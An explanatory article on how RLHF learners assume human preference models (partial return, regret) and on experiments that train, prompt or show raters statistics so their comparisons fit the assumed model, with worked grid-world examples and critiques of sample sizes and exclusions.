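# Changing how people give preferences so that their answers fit the learner's preference model

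## How comparisons become a reward function, and what the learner assumes about raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Usually a person, the rater, compares two samples of behaviour, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A learning program uses many such picks to estimate a reward function, a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score. Developers then train the system to score highly. They have applied the method to simulated robots, video games and chatbots such as ChatGPT.

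To infer a reward function from people's picks, the learner has to assume a preference model, which is a rule by which people turn what they value into choices. If the model is wrong, the learner can draw a false conclusion from a sensible answer. Most attempts to fix this involve finding a preference model that describes people better. A few researchers have instead kept the model and changed the conditions under which people answer, for instance by training the raters or rewording the question, so that the answers fit the model.

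### From clips to a reward function

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as a vehicle's position on a grid. An action is something the agent can do there, such as driving one square north. Each action leads to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number, the reward, to that step. The sum of the rewards is the return. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

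Ordinarily a programmer writes the reward function, which is hard when the goal is to clean a table or scramble an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned it from comparisons instead. Their system ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acted in its environment and improved its policy against the current estimate of the reward function.
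2. The software cut segments, short stretches of states and actions, out of the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to a rater in pairs.
3. A supervised-learning program adjusted the reward estimate to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

Each segment was a clip of one to two seconds. The rater could choose one of two clips, call them equal, or decline to compare them, and spent three to five seconds on an average pair. The agents nearly matched conventional reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks with 700 comparisons. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function, from 900 comparisons given in under an hour.

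Language models fit the same scheme, with the conversation so far as the state and a whole response as a single action. A rater who compares two responses is therefore comparing two one-step segments. People are still needed because programs can check only some kinds of answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that automatic verifiers have driven progress in mathematics and coding, but that reliable ones are difficult or impossible to specify for tasks such as customer service and teaching.

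### The loss and its missing piece

A comparison enters the dataset as two segments, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and a label $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$. The label is (1, 0) if the rater chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The learner never sees the rater's reward function $r$. It tries out candidates $\hat r$ and scores each by its cross-entropy loss on the labels:

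$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\big]$$

Here $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ is the probability that a rater with reward function $\hat r$ would choose the first segment. For one clear choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the candidate reward function assigns to that choice. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 2.30 for 0.1. Minimising the total loss means looking for the reward function under which the observed labels are most likely.

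The labels don't determine $P$, the formula for how a reward function makes one choice more likely than another. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, therefore call the loss under-specified until someone supplies a preference model. Two learners with identical labels but different formulas for $P$ will generally learn different reward functions.

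The formulas in common use give each segment a single number, the segment statistic, and use the logistic function, $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, to turn the difference between two segments' statistics into the probability that a person prefers the first. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and 5 gives 0.993. Under these formulas, people mostly choose the segment with the better statistic, but choose less consistently when the two are close. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings is used to predict who wins. Researchers mostly disagree about which statistic to use.

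### Three candidate statistics

**Partial return** is the sum of the rewards inside the segment, written $\Sigma_\sigma r$:

$$P_{\text{partial}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\big)$$

This was the choice in 2017, and Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that most of the literature still makes it. Its weakness is that it ignores everything before and after the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. The other avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher partial return because only the second has touched anything, but they suspect that most readers would prefer the second.

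**Regret** measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. It needs two more quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return attainable from state $s$. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

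The order inside the brackets flips because lower regret is better. A segment with only optimal actions has zero regret, and any mistake makes the regret positive.

**Change in expected return** compares the agent's prospects at the end of the segment with its prospects at the start, and counts what it earned on the way:

$$\Delta(\sigma) = \Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

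$$P_{\Delta}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\Delta(\sigma_1) - \Delta(\sigma_2)\big)$$

If every action has exactly one possible result, the regret and change-in-expected-return models give every pair of segments the same probability. In that case, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals the reward for the step plus $V^*(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the regret formula cancels the intermediate values and leaves $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Sigma_\sigma r - V^*(s_{\text{end}})$, which is $-\Delta(\sigma)$, the negative of the change in expected return.

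Regret and change in expected return can differ when outcomes depend on chance. In a gamble from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, a safe action yields 0 and a risky one yields 11 or −10 with equal odds, after which the task ends. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is optimal and has zero regret whether it wins or loses, while the safe action has a regret of 0.5. A rater who follows regret should therefore choose a *losing* gamble over the safe action with probability 0.62. For a rater who follows change in expected return, the losing gamble scores −10.5 and the safe action −0.5, so the probability drops to about 1 in 22,000. The probabilities differ because change in expected return includes the luck of the outcome and regret does not. People can plausibly judge by either measure, which is one reason to think the wording of the question might matter.

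### The coin example

In an example without chance, a delivery vehicle moves on a grid, with the rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use for illustration. Each move gives −1. A coin gives +1, and the vehicle can collect it only once. Reaching the goal gives +50 and ends the task. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so its highest possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In segment A, it leaves the direct route and picks up two coins. In segment B, it drives straight towards the goal.

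| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves made | 3 | 3 |
| Coins collected | 2 | 0 |
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Moves from the goal at the end | 6 | 2 |
| Best value from the end | 44 | 48 |
| Change in expected return | −1 + 44 − 45 = −2 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

The partial-return model looks at −1 against −3 and gives A a probability of logistic(2), about 0.88. The regret model looks at 2 against 0 and gives A a probability of logistic(−2), about 0.12. The two models make opposite predictions from the same reward function, and with equal confidence. (In the real experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues the coins stay in place after the vehicle passes, and at best cancel the cost of a move.)

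Suppose the rater answers "B" because B is on its way to the goal, and the learner assumes partial return and has to estimate the rewards for a move, a coin and the goal. Both segments contain three moves, so the move reward cancels. Neither segment reaches the goal, so the goal reward does not appear. Only the two coins remain, and the probability of "B" is logistic(−2*c*), where *c* is the reward for a coin. At the true value, *c* = 1, the loss on this answer is 2.13. It falls to 0.69 at *c* = 0 and to 0.13 at *c* = −1. The learner can explain the answer only by giving coins a negative reward, even though the rater does not think coins are bad.

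A learner that assumes regret draws a different conclusion from the same answer. Segment A commits the vehicle to a route of nine moves instead of five, in exchange for two coins. If the goal is worth reaching, this learner infers from "B" that four extra moves probably lose more reward than two coins add, which is what the rater meant. At the true rewards, the loss is already down to 0.13.

The opposite mismatch can also cause a mistake. A rater who counts only what happens inside the clip would answer "A". A learner that assumes regret and holds the other rewards fixed would then raise its estimate of a coin's value above 2, where the detour becomes worthwhile, and the vehicle would go out of its way for coins.

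### Why a wrong model often gets by

The partial-return model has worked surprisingly well in practice, given examples like this one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Both partial return and regret are sums over the steps of a segment. If the learner is flexible enough to give each state-action pair its own number, and the raters follow regret, then the best-fitting number for each pair is the negated regret of that step, which is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. The learner mistakes it for a reward function and trains the agent on it.

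Using an exact advantage function as the reward does not harm the final behaviour. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the total still acts optimally. It also learns faster, because each step's score already shows whether the action was a mistake. In the coin example, the three steps of B would each score 0 and the steps of A would add up to −2. The three-number learner went wrong because it could not represent these scores.

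Real estimates always contain errors, and the confusion can then cause harm. If the errors give a positive total to some loop (a path that returns to where it began), the agent can go round it forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when it ought to carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing an agent that treated the learned function as reward with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which did better. An agent can therefore do well despite a wrong preference model, so a decent result is weak evidence that the model was right.

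Chatbot training usually treats each response as one segment and ignores later turns. The computation is then the same whether the learned score is called a reward or an advantage. The distinction matters when training covers whole conversations or chains of reasoning, where a response or step can be good because of what it leads to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be useful for language models in these cases.

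### Change the model, or change the answers

The usual remedy is a preference model closer to what people do. Christiano and colleagues made one such adjustment by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious. Modeling preferences with regret instead of partial return was a larger change, and it predicted human labels better in the study that proposed it.

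The regret model also makes a strong assumption, that raters know how the environment works and what the best behaviour would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how this can fail. A rater wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back in on the right. The rater therefore prefers a path that heads left. A learner that assumes the rater knows the grid doesn't wrap around will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

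Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is the bootstrapped return, which is partial return plus $V(s_{\text{end}})$, where $V$ is the rater's estimate, possibly mistaken, of the return after the segment ends. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together. They prove that in any pair $(r, V)$ that reproduces the rater's choices, $r$ correctly represents the rater's preferences over complete futures, so the rater's mistaken beliefs affect $V$ but not $r$. The proof assumes that some reward function can represent those preferences and that the rater judges each segment by the future they imagine following it. The method also works for raters who judge segments by partial return.

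Other recent proposals require different knowledge from raters. Assmus and colleagues also add an estimate of future value, but only for the policy shown, so raters need to guess how that agent will continue and don't need to know the best possible behaviour. Kim and colleagues apply a form of regret to language models, arguing that people judge an unfinished line of reasoning by where it seems to be heading and by what the model could have written instead.

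Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two reasons not to rely only on improving the preference model. The first is that some gap between the model and people's answers will remain whichever model one picks. People differ from one another, and their answers depend on things that are hard to put into a formula. Even the bootstrapped return seems to need a separate $V$ for each rater if their beliefs differ, and datasets commonly pool the answers of many raters.

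The second reason would hold even if we knew exactly how everyone chooses. Preference models differ greatly in the resources they require and the guarantees they provide, so the model that describes people correctly might still be a bad one to learn from.

Partial return takes less computation than regret because the learner only adds up its own reward estimates over each segment and compares the two sums. Regret depends on $V^*$, which changes every time the learner revises its reward estimate. Knox concedes in a set of talk slides, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, that this appears to mean solving the whole task, or approximating a solution, inside the learning loop. The early algorithms did this only with simple reward functions in small grid worlds.

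On guarantees the ranking is reversed. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that regret is identifiable: unlimited labels that follow it, covering every possible pair of segments, pin down a reward function with the same optimal policies as the rater's. Partial return lacks this property in several settings. Go back to the gamble and lower the prize from 11 to 9, so that the safe action becomes the better one. A rater who follows partial return without any randomness still ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, exactly as before. No number of such answers would tell the learner whether to gamble. (In tasks that can end early, partial return is also blind to a constant added to every reward.)

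In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) show that the regret model makes it possible to learn a policy without reinforcement learning. They use a version of the reinforcement learning problem that also rewards the agent for varied behaviour, in which the optimal advantage equals a constant times the logarithm of the optimal policy's probability for the action, $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the regret model eliminates both the reward function and $V^*$, leaving a formula for the labels in terms of the policy alone, which a program can fit by ordinary supervised learning. On a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, the method matched earlier ones that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter as many parameters. Hejna and colleagues also prove that it recovers the optimal policy from unlimited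 comparisons, provided that the comparisons follow regret.

That condition concerns people, so better code cannot satisfy it. Someone who wants the guarantee has a reason to get raters to answer by regret, while a team with a working partial-return system has a reason to get them to answer by partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a third possibility, deliberately collecting a set of answers of each kind. In a lottery, for example, partial-return labels can show that winning is better than losing, and regret labels can show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

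This second remedy is limited because telling raters to judge by regret does not give them the knowledge they need to do so. A rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around will follow the instruction faithfully and still prefer moving left. Changing how raters answer helps most when they understand the task but are answering a different question from the one the learner's model assumes.

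In a loose sense, developers have shaped how raters give preferences from the start. In 2017, contractors had instructions to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in it. That is close to a plain-English definition of partial return, the preference model the learner assumed. Deliberate attempts to fit people's answers to the model came later. Knox and colleagues suggested in 2022 that training or the interface could influence which kind of preference people express, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested three ways of doing it: showing each segment's return or regret beside the clip, teaching raters to work out the number themselves, and changing only the question. Related methods show raters the consequences of a behaviour, point them to the features that matter, or tell them about the agent they are training. Companies that build language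 models rely on written guidelines, rubrics and screening tests.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how raters use their reward function to produce an answer, not the reward function itself. Whether training leaves the reward function unchanged is a separate question. In the coin example, a rater who switches from "A" to "B" after training should still think that a coin is worth 1 and the goal 50. In the experiments, the researchers taught every rater these values beforehand and hid them from the learner, so that they could check whether the learner recovered them.

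## How experiments measure whether raters follow the assumed model

Every preference model takes the rater's reward function as an input, so an experimenter has to know what a rater values to check whether their answers fit a model. Experimenters can't look this up, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues teach raters the rewards before asking for preferences. They can then compare the answers with what each preference model predicts from those rewards.

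The experiments lose some realism because raters apply a reward function that they learned minutes earlier, for a delivery van they have no stake in. Raters in two of the experiments received $7.50 and $3.75 at a rate of $15 an hour, which implies sessions of about 30 and 15 minutes.

### The delivery task

The van moves on a 10-by-10 grid, one cell at a time, in any of four directions. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the task. Hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends it too. Any other move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. If the van drives into a house or the edge of the map, it stays where it is and still loses the 1 or 2 points for the surface.

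Knox and colleagues designed the task for their 2022 study so that bad behaviour would be easy to spot and the best behaviour would be hard to work out. Hitting a sheep is obviously a mistake, but raters have to do some counting to tell whether a short cut over brick beats a longer drive on the road. This makes the task a fairly demanding test of the regret model, which assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour.

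Raters read the rules and drive the van on practice maps, each of which teaches one or two points. They also drive on the map used for the comparisons. Then they see pairs of segments, usually three actions long, and choose the segment they prefer in each pair. They can also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discard the "can't tell" answers. Each rater labels up to 50 pairs.

Each experiment randomly assigns raters to three groups. In most experiments, one group gets an intervention that favours partial return, another gets one that favours regret, and a control group gets neither. The control group usually answers the question "Which path do you prefer?" The January 2025 version of the study had one experiment for each of three interventions: display, training and rewording. The expanded version, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning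 Research* in 2026, adds two more experiments. One trains raters on the delivery task and then has them judge a spaceship in a different grid world. The other rewords the question on a map with tunnels that send the van to a random place. Because of this randomness, regret and change in expected return can predict different preferences, and the researchers target those two models instead.

The choice of pairs differs between experiments. In the display experiment, no two raters saw the same pairs, and in the first round of data collection the two segments in a pair started in different cells. In the training and wording experiments, all three groups labelled the same set of pairs, so the researchers could compare the groups' answers pair by pair. The training experiment used up to 500 pairs and the wording experiment up to 450. The two segments in each of these pairs started in the same cell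 and consisted mostly of random moves.

### Two measures of conformity

One measure is the cross-entropy loss of the target model on a group's labels, computed with the true rewards. If the loss is lower for the trained group than for the control group, the trained raters follow that model more closely.

The loss also depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a rater judges ten pairs, the two segments in each differ by 10 in the statistic, and the rater picks the better one eight times. With the rewards as taught, the model gives the better segment a probability of almost 1 in every pair. Each of the two misses has a loss of about 10, so the average is 2.0. A model that gave every answer a probability of one half would have a lower average loss, 0.69, even though the rater followed the statistic 80% of the time. If we multiply all the rewards by 0.14, the model gives the better segment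 a probability of 0.8, and the average loss drops to 0.50.

Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, only how consistent the model predicts people's choices will be. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore try a fixed list of scales for each set of labels and use the one with the lowest loss. Differences in loss can look small even when they matter. In Knox and colleagues' 2022 data, the loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each option equal probability.

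The other measure, noiseless accuracy, is the share of answers that favor the segment with the better statistic. It ignores the size of the difference, so it treats a difference of 1 and a difference of 50 alike. But unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't rely on the logistic formula to predict how often people err. If both measures improve, the result doesn't depend on people making mistakes exactly as that formula assumes.

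Both measures require the true reward function. A company that collects opinions about chatbot answers does not have this function, so it cannot measure conformity this way on its own data.

### How untrained raters choose

The control groups show which model people follow when nobody steers them. In the four experiments without chance, the noiseless models matched these shares of their answers:

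| Experiment | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the statistic | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Training | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Training, then a new task | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 69.9% |

Regret did better every time. This is stronger evidence because the controls in the training and wording experiments had seen the van's "score so far", which is its partial return, while they practised, but not its regret. (The controls in the display experiment had seen both.) The training and wording controls were separate groups who went through the same procedure, and their results agree to within about a point.

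Raters could also answer "same", so 50% is not the score to expect from guessing. The scores also depend on which pairs were chosen. The display experiment followed the 2022 method, which deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree, so at most one of the models can match the rater's answer on each of those pairs. The percentages therefore describe people's answers to a particular set of questions, and the gap between the two columns is more informative than either column alone.

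The 2022 data may also explain why regret did less well in the display experiment than in the others. Knox and colleagues fitted a model with separate weights for the rewards inside a segment, the value of its end position and the value of its start position. Partial return corresponds to weights of 1, 0 and 0, and regret to 1, 1 and −1. The weights that fitted people's answers were 1, 0.94 and −0.53. People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what it earned on the way, but they adjusted for the start position only about half as much as regret does. In the training and wording experiments, where regret matched about 70% of the controls' answers, both segments started in the same cell, so the start values cancelled and this shortfall made no difference.

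On the map with tunnels, change in expected return matched 67.8% of the control group's answers, and regret matched 65.9%. The difference is too small to show whether untrained people judge the decision or its result.

Partial return is not a neutral default for developers. On the delivery task, it failed to match 45% to 51% of the answers people gave to an ordinary question. Comparisons between interventions should also account for the baselines, because raters start closer to regret, and training them towards it has less room to show an improvement than training them towards partial return.

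### Did raters just learn the rewards better?

An intervention might make raters' answers fit the assumed model better without changing how they judge. For example, a rater who has forgotten that brick carries an extra penalty will make mistakes under any sensible model. If a display or lesson reminds them of the penalty, their answers will fit better, and the researchers could mistake a better memory of the rewards for a new way of judging.

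Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the raters they kept had passed a test on the rules. Their stronger argument is that better knowledge of the rewards should make a group's answers fit every model better. Instead, in the display, training and wording experiments, the labels that fitted a target model best, as measured by loss, always came from the group steered towards that model. Raters trained in partial return also fitted the regret model *worse* than the controls did, which is hard to explain if they had only gained a better grasp of the rewards.

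The opposite comparison is less clear, because raters trained in regret also fitted partial return slightly better than the controls did. Some of them may have learned the rewards better, and the researchers accept that this could be mixed with the training's intended effect. But the same thing happened in the wording experiment, where the groups had identical lessons and only the question differed. Partial return and regret agree on many pairs, so a person who follows one more consistently will often fit the other better too.

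The reply doesn't address the possibility that regret training may have changed what raters know about the task. Regret depends on the best route from each cell as well as on the rewards, and the training makes people practise finding the best score still available. If a rater had always judged by regret but was bad at estimating routes, their answers would fit regret better after training and needn't fit partial return any better, just as if they had switched from one rule to another. A developer might not care, since the labels improve either way, but the difference matters for the claim that the intervention changed only how people turn their reward function into answers.

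### Who stayed in the data

Raters took the comprehension test after labelling. Its questions included what happens when the van runs into a sheep and whether entering the brick area is ever a good choice. The researchers set the pass mark by looking at the distribution of scores. They also excluded anyone who ever preferred a segment that ended at a sheep to one that didn't. In the training and wording experiments, the last pair always offered that choice.

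These rules removed 19 of the 49 raters in the training experiment: 9 of 19 in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 in the regret group. They removed 33 of 60 in the wording experiment: 11 of 20 controls, 9 of 18 who saw the partial-return question and 13 of 22 who saw the regret question. The researchers couldn't find a tenth person who passed in the regret group before the pool of available raters might have changed, so they settled for nine per group. A data-management error erased the record of exclusions in the display experiment. When Knox and colleagues used the same kind of filter in 2022, they dropped 93 of 143 people, 58 for their test scores and 35 for choosing the sheep.

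Random assignment makes groups comparable initially, but excluding raters who fail a test after the intervention can undo this, because the intervention may affect who passes. In the training experiment, the final control group is roughly the better half of those who entered, while the regret group includes nearly everyone. If regret training helped weaker raters pass, the comparison probably understates the training's effect, because the researchers had already removed the weaker controls. If the longer lessons drove careless people away before they finished, the comparison would overstate it. Some of the imbalance could also be luck, since the groups are so small.

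The rule about sheep also excludes people for giving answers that contradict both models, since partial return and regret both strongly favour avoiding the sheep. This should raise the conformity scores somewhat in every group. The results apply to raters who understood the rules and paid attention, who made up fewer than half of the participants in the wording experiment.

### Ten raters and 500 labels

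In the training experiment, each group's labels came from ten people and numbered between 473 and 497 after the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. The statistical tests treat each label, or each matched pair of labels, as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. For example, someone who misunderstood the lesson can get dozens of pairs wrong for the same reason, and someone who dislikes brick roads will dislike them in every clip.

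Statisticians describe the resulting loss of information with the design effect. For *m* labels per rater and a correlation of $\rho$ between two labels from the same rater, it is

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would carry about as much information. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so 500 labels are equivalent to about 145 independent ones. The margin of error around an accuracy of 70% grows from 4 percentage points to 7.5. A difference with *p* = 0.01 when all labels are treated as independent would have a *p* of about 0.17 after this correction.

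The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, so this is an illustration and not a reanalysis of the data. At a correlation of 0.01, the 500 labels would carry as much information as about 336 independent labels, and at 0.2, as much as about 46. Large effects could survive a correction of this size, but small ones might not. It would be safer to calculate one score for each rater and compare the ten scores in one group with the ten in another.

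To arrive at 500 pairs, the researchers divided the labels from the display experiment into smaller and smaller batches and looked for the smallest size at which the target model always made the steered labels at least 100 times as likely as the control labels. That many pairs may not be enough in other experiments. The labels came from dozens of people, and the same number of labels from ten people can contain less information. The display experiment also put the relevant number on the screen, so a sample large enough to detect its effect may be too small to detect the effect of a change of wording.

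This problem affects the display experiment less because it had more raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report 39 in the partial-return group, 43 in the regret group and 42 in the control group from the first round of data collection. Their 2025 version includes a second round and gives totals of 64, 65 and 50.

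## Showing raters the return or regret of each segment

The most direct way to get raters to follow a segment statistic is to show it beside each clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in their PRIVILEGED experiment, so named because the numbers come from the ground-truth reward function, which a real developer would not have.

### What raters saw

All three groups met the numbers while practising. As a rater drove the van, the screen showed four of them:

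- "Score" was the partial return so far.
- "Best possible score from start" was the most money the van could have made from its starting position, $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$.
- "Best possible score given your moves" was the score so far plus the most the van could still make, $\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})$.
- "Opportunity cost" was the difference between the two best possible scores, which is the regret. The researchers explained it as the minimum amount of money lost by taking this route instead of the best one.

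All groups saw the same screens until labelling began. The partial-return group then saw each segment's score and the rewards that made it up. The regret group saw the two best possible scores and the opportunity cost. The control group saw only the clips.

For example, suppose van A starts four moves from the destination, drives one cell away from it, comes back and then moves one cell closer. Van B starts twelve moves away and drives three cells straight towards the destination. On ordinary road without coins, the numbers would be:

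| | Van A | Van B | Group that saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −3 | −3 | Partial return |
| Best possible score from start | 47 | 39 | Regret |
| Best possible score given your moves | 45 | 39 | Regret |
| Opportunity cost | 2 | 0 | Regret |

The two vans have the same score, while the opportunity cost favours B, which made no mistakes.

Each rater answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs. The researchers never told raters to use the numbers, so the experiment tested whether merely seeing a statistic changes people's answers.

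### How much the answers changed

Showing raters the return or regret of each segment changed their answers a lot. The noiseless partial-return model matched 75.3% of the answers from raters who saw the score, compared with 48.6% in the control group. The noiseless regret model matched 75.8% of the answers from raters who saw the opportunity cost, compared with 55.9% in the control group. The cross-entropy loss under the target model also fell in both cases. In the researchers' plots, raters who saw the score paid much less attention to whether the van's prospects had improved by the end of the clip, as expected of people who follow partial return.

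These differences are large compared with their sampling error, even allowing for repeated labels from the same person. If two labels from one rater had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of each difference would be about 4 percentage points.

A bigger concern is that the groups labelled different mixes of pairs. In the first round of data collection, all segments were three actions long. The second round added 25 raters to the partial-return group, 22 to the regret group and 8 to the control group. These raters judged pairs in which one segment ended early. Knox and colleagues had introduced such pairs in 2022 because, without them, a learner that assumed partial return did worse than an agent moving at random. Early-ending pairs made up 46% of the partial-return group's labels (1,173 of 2,532), 41% of the regret group's (1,030 of 2,531) and 21% of the control group's (375 of 1,793).

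These pairs may be easier to judge because many of them compare a segment in which the van reaches the destination or hits a sheep with one in which it is still on the road. The scores then differ by about 50 points, and partial return and regret will usually favour the same segment. The data also exclude anyone who ever chose a segment in which the van hit a sheep, which removes the worst mistakes on these pairs.

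To see how much the mix of pairs could matter, suppose the control group had matched the partial-return model on every early-ending pair. Its overall accuracy of 48.6% would then imply an accuracy of only 35% on the other pairs. With the partial-return group's mix, the control group would have scored 0.46 × 100% + 0.54 × 35%, or about 65%. Even in this extreme case, the mix explains 16.5 of the 26.7 points and leaves about 10 attributable to the display. The same calculation for regret explains 11 of the 19.9 points and leaves about 9.

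The true distortion is probably smaller. If the control group's accuracy were 20 points higher on early-ending pairs than on the rest, the mix of pairs would account for about 5 points of the partial-return gap and 4 points of the regret gap. If early-ending pairs were harder than the rest, the raw comparison would understate the effect of the display. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have released their data, so someone could resolve this by comparing the groups on first-round pairs alone.

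The control group's data are probably also largely the same as the 2022 study's. Both come from 50 raters. Knox and colleagues' dataset contains 1,812 labels, of which 1,437 came from their first round. The remaining 375 exactly match the number in the control group's second round. If they are largely the same data, the control group's lean towards regret repeats the 2022 result rather than confirming it independently. The 2022 exclusions would also fill in the control group's part of the lost record, but not the other two groups' parts.

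### Why raters overrule a number in plain view

About a quarter of the answers still did not match the statistic on the screen. Some of this is probably carelessness, but the display also lets raters choose for other reasons. In the example above, both vans have a score of −3. A rater who saw only the scores might choose B because it drove sensibly, although partial return gives no reason to prefer either.

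The regret group had a different difficulty, because its screen showed three numbers for each segment and only one of them was the regret. A rater who picked the higher "best possible score given your moves" would choose A, by 45 to 39, even though A has the higher regret, because that comparison ignores how much closer A started to the destination. Knox and colleagues thought it plausible in 2022 that people ignore the starting position this way, and their fitted weights suggested that people partly do. Showing only the opportunity cost might have worked better, although raters would have had to remember that lower is better.

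The question also asked about behaviour, not score. A person can read the score correctly and still think that the other van drove better.

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) propose a method that starts with a rough reward function, such as one that rewards a robot arm for getting close to an object, and uses comparisons to learn a correction. To try it with real people, they asked five volunteers to compare animations of a simulated arm opening a window, with 400 comparisons in each training run. The interface showed each segment's cumulative reward above its animation. The researchers wanted a decision on every pair and meant the number as a tiebreaker for when the volunteers couldn't tell which segment was better.

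In comparisons like the one Cao and colleagues illustrate, most of the volunteers preferred the segment with the *lower* cumulative reward. The researchers' explanation is that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a person watching. They don't report how often this happened, so it is weak evidence about displays in general. The study mainly compared two learning algorithms, and all the volunteers used the same interface, so it can't show how their answers would have differed without the numbers.

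The delivery raters had just learned that the goal was to make as much money as possible, so the score measured something they had agreed to pursue. The volunteers in the robot study instead had a description of the task and their own sense of good movement, and the reward function was someone else's attempt to express the task in numbers. A display probably influences raters more when they accept the number as a measure of success, but most real preference data comes from people who haven't first learned a reward function.

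### What happens if the number is only an estimate

The display experiment is a proof of concept because it needs the reward function that the learner is trying to find. A developer who already had this function could calculate the labels without raters. Displaying regret also requires solving the task first, at least approximately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the experiment as a test of how susceptible people's preferences are to influence, and call it untenable for real data collection.

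A possible workaround is to show raters the learner's current reward estimate. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reward estimate can be viewed as a predictor of the rater's preferences, so raters would see the learner's prediction of their answer before giving it.

In the coin example, segment A makes four extra moves for two coins and has a regret of 2, while segment B has a regret of 0. If the learner has overestimated the value of a coin at 3 instead of 1, the detour appears to gain 6 points and lose 4. The screen would then show an opportunity cost of 0 for A and 2 for B, wrongly making A look like the better segment.

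Suppose also that three quarters of the raters choose the segment with the lower number, while the rest judge for themselves and answer "B". The learner receives 75% "A" answers. Under the regret model, the probability of "A" is

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{logistic}(2c - 4)$$

where $c$ is the value of a coin. This equals 0.75 when $c$ is about 2.55, so a learner that fits only the new answers will lower its estimate from 3 to 2.55.

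After this apparent progress, the estimate stays at 2.55 however many batches follow. At that value, the detour still appears worthwhile and the screen shows a lower cost for A, so each new batch again contains 75% "A" answers. The estimate would fall below 2, where the screen would start to show a lower cost for B, only if more than half of the raters chose B despite the screen.

Checking how well the reward function predicts new labels, the usual test, would miss this error. The learner would predict that 75% of new answers will be "A", and 75% of them would be. A developer who relied only on this test would conclude that the reward function reflected what the raters want, when most of the raters had copied it.

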